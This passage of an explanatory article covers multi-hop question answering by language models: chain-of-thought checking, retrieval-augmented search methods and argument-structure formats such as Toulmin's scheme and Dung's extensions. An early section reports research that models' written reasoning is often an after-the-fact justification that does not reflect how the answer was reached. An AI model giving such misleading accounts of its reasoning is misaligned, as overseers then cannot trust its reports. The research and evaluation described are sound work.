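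On MuSiQue, the larger models got the whole chain right in 45 to 65% of cases and the answer right more often, with the widest gap for DeepSeek R1. Some of the right answers without a fully correct chain came from wrong steps. Others may have come from sound chains with an unnecessary hop, because the researchers counted a chain as fully correct only if it had exactly the required number of hops.

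Marking steps by hand takes about four minutes for each MuSiQue answer. Yadav and colleagues tried having GPT-4.1 mini do it, but on MuSiQue it agreed with the human markers only 47 to 78% of the time, depending on which model had written the answer.

Models can also find the right answer while reasoning but not give it as their final answer, though this explained few of the errors in Tran and Kiela's test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got a four-hop question wrong using a single chain of reasoning, the right answer appeared in that chain only about 4% of the time.

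Steps written after the model has settled on an answer are the hardest to detect, because every sentence may be true and relevant. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that written reasoning is often a justification made up afterwards. Changing a step to see whether the answer changes is an imperfect test, because if the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the steps or may have corrected the altered one. Also asking for an answer without steps helps a little, since a model that gets the question right that way may not have relied on its steps.

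Even an honest chain leaves out something that a checker needs. Here is one about the vehicle at Mill Bridge:

> V weighs 19 tonnes. Vehicles over 18 tonnes may not cross. V is a fire engine. The limit does not apply to fire engines on an emergency call. So V may cross.

A chain of thought puts sentences in order but doesn't specify which earlier statements each step depends on. The word "so" signals that the conclusion follows from something earlier without identifying what. If V weighs 17 tonnes, it may still cross, but for a different reason, and the exception no longer matters. If V is not on an emergency call, the conclusion fails, even though the chain doesn't include the claim that it was on one.

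## When the facts are in documents: finding them and combining them

Written steps help a model combine facts it already has. When the facts are in a company's files or on the web, a search program first has to find them and put them in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A wrong answer can then come from the search or from the model.

### Telling a failed search from a failed combination

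A tester can separate finding facts from combining them by asking the same questions four times and changing only what the model reads. The scores here are invented.

| Run | What the model reads | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passages that the search returned | 48% |
| 2 | Only the supporting passages | 75% |
| 3 | The supporting passages mixed with distractors | 62% |
| 4 | The same as run 3, plus a sentence saying where the supporting passages are | 67% |

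The best distractors for run 3 are the irrelevant passages that the search returned. Run 3 then differs from run 1 only in including every supporting passage, so the 14-point gap between them is due to failed searches. Telling the model where the supporting passages are raises the score by 5 points, mostly on questions where it had overlooked a passage. Removing the distractors raises it by another 8 points.

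In run 2, the model is given all the evidence and nothing else, and it still gets 25% of the questions wrong. Some of these errors are failures to combine facts, but others are misread passages or marking mistakes. To separate them, the tester can also ask each single-hop question with its own passage, as when measuring the compositionality gap. A further run with no passages shows how many questions the model can answer from memory.

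Logs of what a system retrieved can replace some of these runs if they record whether the system saw every supporting passage. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors of search agents, models that search repeatedly before answering. It counts an error as a "synthesis" failure if the agent opened at least one supporting page and still answered wrongly. These failures made up 48 to 60% of all questions on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. But an agent that opened the first page and never found the second would also be counted, so the figure overstates failures to combine facts.

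### The least visible passage

Zhang and colleagues did runs 2 to 4 on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 multiple-choice questions about invented news events from NeoQA. Each prompt held 18 passages, divided into beginning, middle and end blocks of six.

They first put both supporting passages in the same block and varied the distance between them. This usually changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, whereas moving both to another block could change it by almost 15. They then put the passages in different blocks. The table shows MuSiQue accuracy for two of the models.

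| Model | Both at the beginning | Both in the middle | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 29.7% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% |

With one passage in each block, accuracy was closer to the score for the worse block, which the researchers call the weakest link effect. Some drop is expected because the model needs both passages. If it found each one independently, the mixed score should be the geometric mean of the two same-block scores, which is √(29.7 × 18.7) ≈ 23.6% for Ministral. The actual score was lower than that but above 18.7%. The researchers found the same pattern on three- and four-hop questions and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

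Run 4 added a sentence beginning "The answer is in Document X and Document Y". On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy for every model in every position. Ministral gained only 1.7 points when the passages were at the beginning but about 8 when they were in the middle or at the end. Gains on NeoQA were smaller, at most 6.4 points, and position mattered less there even without the added sentence.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that overlooked evidence explains most of the harm done by distractors. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models can combine facts and are mainly held back by not recognising the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when it received only the two supporting passages, and an average of 23.3% with the distractors added. The hint recovered about 10 of the 17 points lost. But the model still got about 60% wrong when it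 received only the supporting passages. Some of those answers were right but worded differently from the expected answer, and the researchers estimate that more lenient marking would add 8 to 15 points. That still leaves about half of the questions wrong for some other reason, such as a failure to combine the facts.

Hints that pointed to the wrong passages lowered accuracy on MuSiQue, where the first fact determines which second fact to look for, but had little effect on NeoQA, where models can often find the two facts separately. NeoQA's answer options may also have helped the models recover from the wrong hints.

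Thinking made Qwen3 8B much more resistant to misleading hints. On NeoQA it did as well with distractors as without, though it wrote about six times as many tokens. On MuSiQue the distractors still lowered its score, and the correct hint raised it by 2.6 to 5.4 points. The study did not test the much larger commercial models, which may overlook less.

### Why one missing passage matters so much

The search has to find a passage before the model can use it, and the model may still overlook it. If the search finds each passage independently with probability q, it finds all k passages that a question needs with probability qᵏ, the same arithmetic as for the steps of a written chain. If q is 80%, the search finds all three passages for a three-hop question only about 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

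In *SAG2*, Wu, Liang and Li (2026) tested passage retrieval on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions in which each step depends on the one before. They started with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Its top ten results contained 54.5% of the supporting passages but the complete set for only 17.5% of the questions.

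Their own system, SAG2, searches again using terms from the passages it has already found. It did much better, and we can use its results to check the formula.

| Hops | Supporting passages found | Complete sets predicted by qᵏ | Complete sets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9% | 86.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 85.3% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% |

The formula is almost exact for two and three hops, but for four it predicts worse results than those observed, probably because misses tend to fall on the same questions. About a quarter of the passages that SAG2 missed on four-hop questions came after another missed passage in the same chain.

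An average over passages can therefore make a search look much better than it is for multi-hop questions. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) gives credit for a question only if the search returns every supporting passage. That measure is better for choosing a search system for such questions, although a model can sometimes fill in a missing fact from memory.

### Why the second passage is hard to find

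The other common way to search is dense retrieval. A model converts the question and every passage into vectors called embeddings, and the program returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Like BM25, it compares each passage with the question alone, which is often the wrong comparison for the second hop.

Wu and colleagues use the example question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage gives Hort's birthplace as Montebello, New York, and another places Montebello in Rockland County. The question doesn't mention Montebello, and a passage about the village need not mention Hort. BM25's top 100 results included the first passage but not the second. The second passage is easy to find once the search includes the name Montebello.

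Taking more results from the first search helps surprisingly little. When Wu and colleagues used a scoring model to pick the best ten of BM25's top 100 results, those ten included 67.9% of the supporting passages. Scoring more than three times as many BM25 results raised this only to 69.8%. *BridgeRAG* (2026) therefore scores each second-hop passage against both the question and the first passage.

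Some questions that need two passages don't have this problem. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) contrasts asking which of two named people was born earlier with asking the nationality of a film's director. The first question names both people, so a single search can find both passages. The second doesn't name the director, so the system has to read the passage about the film first.

Even questions labelled as multi-hop may be of the easy kind. *PRISM* (2026) examined 50 such questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, and found that only 3 needed a bridge entity that the question didn't name. This explained why following links between facts had not improved its system's results. It's worth reading a sample of one's own questions before adopting a more complicated search method.

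### Alternating search with reasoning

If the second search depends on the result of the first, the obvious remedy is to search more than once. Self-ask with a search engine already did this, running a separate search for each follow-up question. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, which takes new queries from the model's chain of thought.

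1. Search with the question and keep the best few paragraphs.
2. Have the model write the next sentence of its reasoning, based on the question, the paragraphs so far and its earlier sentences. If it writes more than one sentence, discard the rest.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model writes "answer is" or has taken eight steps, keeping at most 15 paragraphs.
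5. Give all the paragraphs to the model in a fresh prompt and have it answer the question.

One of their examples asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. Its Wikipedia page doesn't give the country. The model first writes that Mack Rides made it, and a search with that sentence brings up evidence about the company, which is German.

With GPT-3, IRCoT found more of the supporting paragraphs than a single search did, by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Answer F1 rose by 7.1, 7.1 and 13.2 points respectively. On a fourth dataset, IIRC, it found 21.2 points more of the supporting paragraphs, but the answers did not improve, probably because GPT-3 already knew many of the facts.

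Each extra round requires another model call, and a mistake in one round can misdirect the next search. If the model names the wrong manufacturer, the program will look up the wrong company.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two successors from 2025. In Search-o1, the model decides while reasoning when to search and what to search for, and a separate step condenses the results before the model continues. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own queries, rewarding it for correct final answers. The paper found that repeated search does not always help a small model. With dense retrieval and a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-o1 scored higher than a single search on HotpotQA (33.8% against 19.0%) but lower on MuSiQue (12.6% against 21.0%).

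Models trained as search agents benefit more consistently. Wang and colleagues' agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, gets a list of short snippets, opens the pages that look useful and searches again. They compared it with a single BM25 search on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and about 100,000 web pages. The last column shows their own version, which lets the agent filter pages by title or section heading and open one section at a time.

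| Question set | One search | Repeated search, whole pages | Repeated search, single sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.9% (1,000 tokens) | 43.7% (20,000) | 45.3% (14,000) |
| MuSiQue | 7.8% (2,000) | 26.1% (43,000) | 29.2% (21,000) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2.2% (2,000) | 34.7% (68,000) | 37.2% (46,000) |

Repeated search improved accuracy on every set but used 20 to 34 times as many tokens per question. Opening single sections cut token use by about a third to a half without lowering accuracy. The HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores count only exact matches with the expected answer, so they understate how often the agent was right.

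Stronger models have made finding the supporting passages much easier. When Wu and colleagues let Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, call BM25 up to three times, it found 83.9% of MuSiQue's supporting passages, compared with 54.5% for a single BM25 search. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, with SAG2 as its search tool, found 95.4% of the passages, and it found the complete set for 89.1% of the questions.

SAG2's own results show why the later rounds of search matter. After each search, a scoring model uses the passages already found to help judge whether a new passage supplies a fact that the answer needs. Hiding the earlier passages from this model lowered the share of supporting passages found from 86.6% to 76.3%. *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) reports a similar result for a different system. That system found every supporting passage for 57.0% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 39.2% for the best alternative,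 and removing the later rounds of search hurt its performance the most.

### Searching a graph of entities

A system can also connect the passages in advance, so that one search covers several hops. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a graph whose nodes are people, places and other things that the passages mention.

Before any questions arrive, a language model reads every passage and writes down its facts as triples, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and (Montebello, located in, Rockland County). Each triple links two nodes, and the system adds links between names that look like variants of each other. When a question comes in, the model picks out the names in it, here Erik Hort, and the system finds the matching nodes.

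It then runs Personalized PageRank, which simulates a walk along the links. The walk starts at the question's nodes and at each step either follows a link or jumps back to the start, with a setting of 0.5 controlling how often it does so. It therefore spends most of its time near the question's entities. The score of a passage is

score = Σ (share of the walk spent at entity e) × (number of times the passage mentions e)

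summed over all entities e. The walk from Hort reaches Montebello in one step, so the passage about Montebello scores well although it shares little wording with the question.

HippoRAG's gains depended heavily on the question set. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its top five results contained 89.1% of the supporting passages, compared with 68.2% for the dense retriever it builds on. On MuSiQue, the gain was only from 49.2% to 51.9%, and on HotpotQA HippoRAG did slightly worse than the retriever. The researchers attribute part of the large gain to 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions, which centre on entities and so suit the method. HippoRAG was 10 to 30 times cheaper per question than IRCoT and 6 to 13 times faster. Using it as the search step within IRCoT worked better than either alone on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

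GraphRAG, from Microsoft, also has a model extract entities and relations, but it then groups related entities and writes a summary of each group. To answer a question, it generates partial answers from the summaries and merges them. This suits questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are.

Building these graphs is slow and expensive. Wu and colleagues report that preparing MuSiQue's 11,656 passages took about 10 hours with GraphRAG and 2.3 hours with HippoRAG 2, a later version of HippoRAG. Preparation plus 1,000 searches cost about $51 with GraphRAG and $8 with HippoRAG 2. SAG2 prepared the same collection in under three seconds and cost $4.33 for 1,000 searches, because it does its model work when a question arrives. If the collection never changes, HippoRAG 2 becomes cheaper than SAG2 after roughly 2,000 questions, but if documents change often, its graph needs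 constant updating.

Whether graph retrieval finds more than plain retrieval depends on what it is compared with. Fan and colleagues found that, when each method searched once, graph methods beat dense retrieval by an average of 27 points on multi-hop questions and by only 0.5 points on others. But their dense retriever searched all of Wikipedia, while the graph methods searched only the passages that came with the benchmark's questions. Much of the 27-point gap could come from the graph methods' easier search.

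Comparisons on the same passages show smaller differences. HippoRAG 2 retrieved 73.8% of MuSiQue's supporting passages in its top ten, against 64.1% for dense retrieval with the same embedding model. Switching to a better embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, raised dense retrieval to 77.3%. The graph can still help a strong embedding model. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) built HippoRAG 2 on NV-Embed-v2 and gained an average of 7 points on multi-hop questions over that model alone. The earlier graph methods they tested, including GraphRAG and the original HippoRAG, did worse than the strongest embedding models.

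*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) reports nearly equal best scores on one multi-hop dataset, 54.4% for plain retrieval and 53.8% for HippoRAG. Which method scored higher depended on passage length. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that plain retrieval worked better for simple factual questions about novels, but graph methods did better than plain retrieval as the questions became more complex. It is sensible to try a good embedding model and repeated search first, and to build a graph if the collection is stable and many questions still fail because a second passage they need was not retrieved.

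### What an entity graph leaves out

Reducing a passage to triples also loses information. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), a model that received only triples correctly answered 41.2% of the questions in one multi-hop set, compared with 48.5% when it also received the source text. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call this loss of context a critical flaw of the original HippoRAG, and HippoRAG 2 adds the passages to the graph.

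That restores the wording but not the logical relations between statements. A link in an entity graph mainly shows that two things appear together in a fact, whereas some other kinds of graph record which statements support which conclusions. In the river-crossing example, an entity graph could connect the 18-tonne limit with the exemption for fire engines, so that a search for one also finds the other. But it would not mark the first as a rule and the second as its exception, so the model would still have to work that out before deciding whether V may cross.

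## Setting out premises, their roles and the links between them

An argument structure records the logical relations that an entity graph leaves out. It connects premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion with inferential links, and marks the role of each premise. Models can produce such structures from text, but building one by hand first makes their work easier to judge.

### Building a structure by hand

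1. Write the conclusion as a full statement. For a yes-or-no question, write both possible answers.
2. List the premises, one statement to a line, and note where each came from.
3. Give each premise a role. Evidence is a particular fact that supports the conclusion. A rule is a general statement that permits the step from the evidence to the conclusion. An exception stops a rule from applying. A condition is a further fact that must hold before a rule or exception applies. If no premise supplies a condition, list it anyway and mark it as missing.
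4. Group the premises. Those that support a conclusion only together are linked, and share one link. Those that each support it alone are convergent, and each gets its own link.
5. Add an intermediate conclusion wherever a later step uses something that no premise states.
6. Attach each exception to the step that uses the rule it limits, not to the conclusion.

For the bridge question, this gives the following statements:

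- (1) V weighs 19 tonnes. *Evidence*
- (2) Vehicles over 18 tonnes may not cross Mill Bridge. *Rule*
- (3) The limit does not apply to fire engines on an emergency call. *Exception to (2)*
- (4) V is a fire engine. *Condition of (3)*
- (5) V is on an emergency call. *Condition of (3), missing*
- (6) A vehicle may cross unless a rule forbids it. *Rule, unstated*
- (7) The limit does not apply to V. *Intermediate conclusion*
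- (8) V may not cross. *Possible answer*
- (9) V may cross. *Possible answer*

Five links join them:

- L1: (1) and (2) together support (8).
- L2: (3), (4) and (5) together support (7).
- L3: (7) defeats L1.
- L4: (6) supports (9).
- L5: (8) defeats L4.

The exemption has two conditions, and the question supplies only one, that V is a fire engine. Without the emergency call, L2 does not work and nothing defeats L1, so the answer is that V may not cross. Because the list marks the emergency call as missing, a reader can give the more useful answer that V may not cross unless it is on an emergency call.

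Now suppose V is on an emergency call. The exemption applies, and L3 defeats the argument from V's weight. That removes the reason to think V may not cross, but it doesn't give a reason to think V may. That requires the further premise that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. People rarely state this premise, and a chain of thought that goes straight from the exemption to "So V may cross" relies on it without stating it. The conclusion is only as reliable as the list of rules. If the council has closed the bridge for repairs and the list omits that rule, V still may not cross.

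### Evidence, rules and exceptions

The idea of giving premises different roles owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he questioned the old habit of dividing every argument into a major premise, a minor premise and a conclusion. He doubted that the two kinds of premise had enough in common to share a name. He pointed out that lawyers distinguish many more kinds of statement, including testimony, interpretations of a statute and claims to exemption from a law.

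Toulmin's best-known example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. A challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls such facts data. The challenger may then ask "How do you get there?" Another fact about Harry would not answer this, because the same question would arise about that fact. The answer has to be a general rule that permits the step, such as that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. He calls this rule a warrant.

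*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes the other parts of the scheme. Backing supports the warrant, here the laws on nationality. A qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion, as in "presumably, Harry is a British subject". A rebuttal is a circumstance that would upset the argument, such as Harry's parents being aliens or Harry having become an American.

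In the bridge example, V's weight is the datum, the 18-tonne limit is the warrant and the exemption is a rebuttal. The traffic order that imposes the limit would be the backing. Backing needs separate attention because different kinds of rule need different kinds of support. Toulmin contrasts three rules that look alike: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The first rests on a system of classification, the second on a set of laws and the third on a set of statistics, so checking each one requires a different kind of source.

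A statement's role depends on the argument it appears in as well as its wording. Toulmin accepts that one sentence can report a fact in one argument and permit an inference in another. "V is a fire engine" is a condition of an exception here, but it would be evidence in an argument that V must carry a ladder.

Toulmin also distinguishes evidence from the absence of an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda is enough to presume that he is British. Learning that his parents were not aliens only confirms the presumption by removing one possible objection. Similarly, V's weight and the limit are enough to conclude that V may not cross, without proof that it is not on an emergency call.

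The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor describes an Italian rule that makes a producer liable for harm its product causes to a consumer, unless it turns out that the producer was not at fault. The consumer doesn't have to prove fault. If people had to rule out every exception before using a rule, they could rarely use one. But a conclusion reached this way is defeasible, which means that new information can overturn it even if every original premise was true.

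### Linked and convergent support

Sartor illustrates linked premises with a 100-euro fine for driving through the city centre at more than 50 km per hour. Neither John's presence in the centre nor his speed is a reason to fine him on its own, but together they are. His example of convergent premises is two witnesses who each say that Mary was at the scene of a crime. Either statement alone would support the conclusion.

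The difference between linked and convergent premises matters when a premise turns out to be false. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, an entry by a French research laboratory, gives the philosopher Douglas Walton's reason for keeping the distinction. Refuting one premise is enough to refute a linked argument, but each convergent argument must be refuted separately. Suppose two premises are each 90% likely to be true, independently of each other. If they are linked, the chance that the argument has the premises it needs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If either is enough alone, the chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. Someone who treats two linked premises as convergent will therefore be too confident in the argument.

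The hops of a multi-hop question, such as the two facts about Lennon, are always linked. Other cases are harder to classify. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, discusses an argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. These facts can reasonably be read as two separate signs or as one combined sign.

Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, divide the proposed tests for telling linked from convergent arguments into those that check whether each premise is relevant alone and those that measure how much support the premises give. They call the problem unsolved in their subtitle. In *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), Hitchcock argues that the two differ in type of support, and that it is futile to define the distinction by how much an argument weakens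 when a premise fails.

Writing down the rule is a practical way to decide whether premises are linked or convergent. Sartor allows each argument only one rule, so premises in the same rule are linked and premises with separate rules are convergent. The rule "People in wet swimming suits have usually been swimming" mentions only the suit, while a rule that mentions both the suit and the hair links them. The writer has to decide which rule to defend. At Mill Bridge, the premises are linked because the wording of the exemption includes both the fire engine and the emergency call.

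### Patterns that come with questions

Writers often leave the rule unstated. Walton collected common patterns of argument, called argument schemes, that help to supply it. Godden and Walton (2007) describe these schemes as stereotypical patterns of defeasible reasoning. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and it is then up to an objector to challenge it. Walton's 1996 list has 26 schemes, including arguments from analogy, precedent and example.

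Argument from expert opinion has three linked premises: a person is an expert in some field, the person asserts a statement, and the statement belongs to that field. The conclusion is that the statement is plausibly true. The argument comes with six critical questions: how credible the expert is, whether the statement is in the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether there is evidence for the statement. Once someone asks one of these questions, the presumption that the statement is true lapses until there is a satisfactory answer.

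Suppose a document quotes a council engineer as saying that Mill Bridge can carry 25 tonnes. A model could easily copy this into a structure as a plain fact. Under the scheme, the engineer's statement is instead evidence, and "the bridge can carry 25 tonnes" is an intermediate conclusion. Each critical question marks a place to attach a condition or an exception, such as that the engineer works on drains and knows little about bridges. This takes more effort, so it is worth doing mainly for statements on which the answer depends.

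### Attacking a conclusion or a step

Toulmin's account of rebuttals covers both circumstances that set a rule aside and circumstances that defeat the conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock separates these in *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion in this case, whether or not the conclusion is true.

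In Pollock's example, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, a reliable person, says that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts the argument from Herbert's statement. That statement no longer counts against the original conclusion, but Simon's remark gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can still be right by accident. Pollock draws a rebutting defeater as an arrow to the conclusion and an undercutting one as an arrow to the step from premises to conclusion.

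The exemption at Mill Bridge is an undercutter. It removes the weight limit for certain vehicles but leaves open whether they may cross, which is why "V may cross" needed another premise. A rule that fire engines may always use the bridge would be a rebutter, because it and the weight limit would give opposite answers. Someone would then have to decide which rule takes priority. An undercutter defeats an argument without that decision, because nothing in the argument counts against the undercutter.

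A case from Sartor, based on Italian law, contains both kinds of attack. John culpably smashes Tom's car, so he is liable. But John lacked mental capacity at the time, and a rule that people without capacity are not liable rebuts the first argument and takes priority over it. However, his incapacity was his own fault, because he had taken illegal drugs. A third rule removes the protection in such cases, which undercuts the second argument and leaves John liable.

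To record an undercutter, a diagram needs something in the inference step that the attack can point to. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) adds a small empty node in the middle of the step for this purpose. Labels such as L1 serve the same purpose in the bridge example. The same term can mean different things in different systems. In an argument that it rained because the lawn is wet, Pirozelli and colleagues count "The lawn isn't wet at all" as a rebuttal, although it denies the premise and Pollock's rebutters deny the conclusion.

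### Which arguments survive

When several arguments attack one another, it can be hard to see which ones to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a method for working this out that uses only a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which, regardless of their content.

A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. Dung writes F(S) for all the arguments that S defends:

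F(S) = {A : S attacks every argument that attacks A}

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. With a finite number of arguments, one can find it by starting with the empty set ∅ and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The first round gives the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds the arguments defended by those already in the set. No round removes an argument that an earlier one added, so the process always ends.

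Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker says, "Your government doesn't recognise mine" (i₁). The other replies, "Yours doesn't recognise mine either" (a). The first answers, "But yours is a terrorist government" (i₂). Here i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. Then

F(∅) = {i₂}
F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}
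F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}

so the grounded extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. The charge of terrorism survives only because nobody answered it. The method shows which arguments stand among those on the list, and a false but unchallenged argument stands as firmly as a true one.

The bridge question has three possible arguments. Limit concludes from V's weight that it may not cross. Exemption concludes that the limit does not apply to V, and attacks Limit. Permission concludes that V may cross because no rule forbids it, and Limit attacks it. If V is not known to be on an emergency call, nobody can construct Exemption, and

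F(∅) = {Limit}
F({Limit}) = {Limit}

If V is on an emergency call,

F(∅) = {Exemption}
F({Exemption}) = {Exemption, Permission}
F({Exemption, Permission}) = {Exemption, Permission}

and V may cross. The direction of each attack matters. Limit and Permission reach opposite conclusions, so one might record each as attacking the other. Without the emergency call, the grounded extension would then be empty and the question would have no answer. The attack should run one way, because a permission that exists only by default gives way to a prohibition.

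Sometimes it is right to accept none of the arguments. Pollock imagines a windowless room into which Jones comes with the news that it is raining, followed by Smith, who says it isn't. If both are equally reliable, he thinks one should believe neither. The grounded extension is likewise empty, since the two arguments attack each other and no other argument defends either. Dung also defines preferred extensions, the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. This example has two, one with Jones's argument and one with Smith's. Preferred extensions are useful for listing the positions a reasonable person could take.

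A court has to reach a decision even when the evidence is evenly balanced. In Sartor's example, two experts disagree about whether smoking caused a patient's cancer, and if neither is more convincing, the side with the burden of proof loses. Someone answering a question from two contradictory documents usually has no such rule, so they should report the disagreement.

### Entailment trees

Many multi-hop questions involve no exceptions, so a simpler format is enough. An entailment tree shows which statements together lead to each conclusion, from the known facts up to the answer. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 of these trees for school science questions.

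They write a tree as a line of text in which "&" means "and" and "->" means "entails". A question about the birthplace of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" would come out as

sent1 & sent2 -> int1: Yoko Ono was the spouse of the performer of Imagine; int1 & sent3 -> hypot

where sent1 to sent3 are the facts about the performer, the marriage and Ono's birth in Tokyo, int1 is an intermediate conclusion, and hypot is the final answer written as a statement. Unlike a chain of thought, the tree names the statements that each step uses.

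Three trained annotators wrote the trees. For each question they received a pool of possibly relevant facts, marked those they expected to use, and built the tree upwards from the facts. They could add facts the pool lacked. Each step had to make a single inference, and the tree had to include everything a young child would need to know. Another annotator then reviewed each tree. The average tree had 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and the longest had 17 steps. The work took about 20 minutes per question, or roughly 600 paid hours in total.

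Dalvi and colleagues count a step as valid if a person would typically draw the conclusion, so steps need not be strictly deductive. But the format cannot mark exceptions or attacks. It also gives each conclusion only one group of supporting statements, so it cannot represent a second, independent reason.

The bridge question could be fitted into a tree by rewriting the limit as "Vehicles over 18 tonnes may not cross, except fire engines on an emergency call". To reach "V may not cross", the tree would then need the fact that V is not a fire engine on an emergency call. The question doesn't supply that fact, so the tree supports neither answer. The rewritten rule requires evidence that no exception applies, a requirement that Toulmin's distinction avoids. This strictness may be useful where missing an exception would be dangerous, as with the dose of a medicine, but it is a poor fit for rules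 with many rare exceptions.

### A current system: GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns Toulmin's scheme into software for people who argue from collections of documents. The software has six types of node for Toulmin's roles and a seventh for groups that the user creates. A table specifies which types each kind of link may join. For example, backing can support only a warrant, while a rebuttal can attack a claim, its evidence or a warrant. Each node records its source and whether the user has confirmed, questioned or rejected it.

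A model extracts the arguments from the documents into a graph, which then stays fixed. The user works on a separate graph, copying in nodes, writing new ones and setting evidence aside to see what still holds without it. The model can propose changes to the user's graph, but they take effect only if the user accepts them.

In one of the researchers' demonstrations of GroundWork, an imagined user enters the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes when added to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim, 12 of them from studies in mice, and 4 against. Applying the mouse results to patients needs a warrant, and none of the papers includes one, so GroundWork marks the warrant as inferred. In the one late-stage trial in the collection, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The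 user narrows the claim to mice. Counting the evidence would have favoured the original claim by four to one, but writing out the warrant showed where the claim was weak.

The researchers also gave hour-long guided demonstrations to four professionals, including a lawyer, an immunologist and a consultant. The professionals recognised the roles from their own work but pointed out that a role does not determine how much a piece of evidence should count. For the lawyer, a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings. The consultant worried about losing control, because working through documents was also a way of understanding them. With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the software saves time.

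Vink and colleagues say that GroundWork has limited support for claims that hold only if another condition is met. The bridge question is difficult because it involves such a claim. A user could enter the exemption as a rebuttal of the weight limit, but the main links cannot join "V is a fire engine" and "V is on an emergency call" to that rebuttal as conditions that must both hold. The exemption would appear as an objection to the limit even if one condition were missing, and the user would have to notice that it does not yet apply.

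### What each format records and costs

| Format | What it can express | What it leaves out | Work to fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment tree | Which statements together lead to each conclusion | Exceptions, attacks and independent reasons | About 20 minutes for a school science question |
| Toulmin's scheme | Evidence, rule, backing, strength and exceptions for one step | How an exception depends on its own conditions | Up to six entries per step, some of which the text rarely states |
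| Dung's method | Which arguments attack which, and which survive | Everything inside an argument | Little, once someone has built the arguments |
| GroundWork | Toulmin's roles across many documents, with sources and the user's judgments | Conditions that must hold together | Seven types of node and 15 of link, though a model makes the first draft |
| List of statements and links | Linked premises, exceptions and their conditions | Strength and source, unless the writer adds them | Nine statements and five links for the four sentences about the bridge |

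The formats can be used together. The list for Mill Bridge supplied the arguments for Dung's calculation. That calculation could not have shown that the emergency call was missing, because it treats each argument as a single item.

An entailment tree records everything that matters for a plain chain of facts, such as the ones behind the questions about "Imagine". The longer list is worth the extra work when a rule has exceptions, sources conflict, or someone will have to revise the answer as new facts arrive. Whether such a structure also makes a model's own answers more accurate is a separate question.

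## Having a model extract the structure from text

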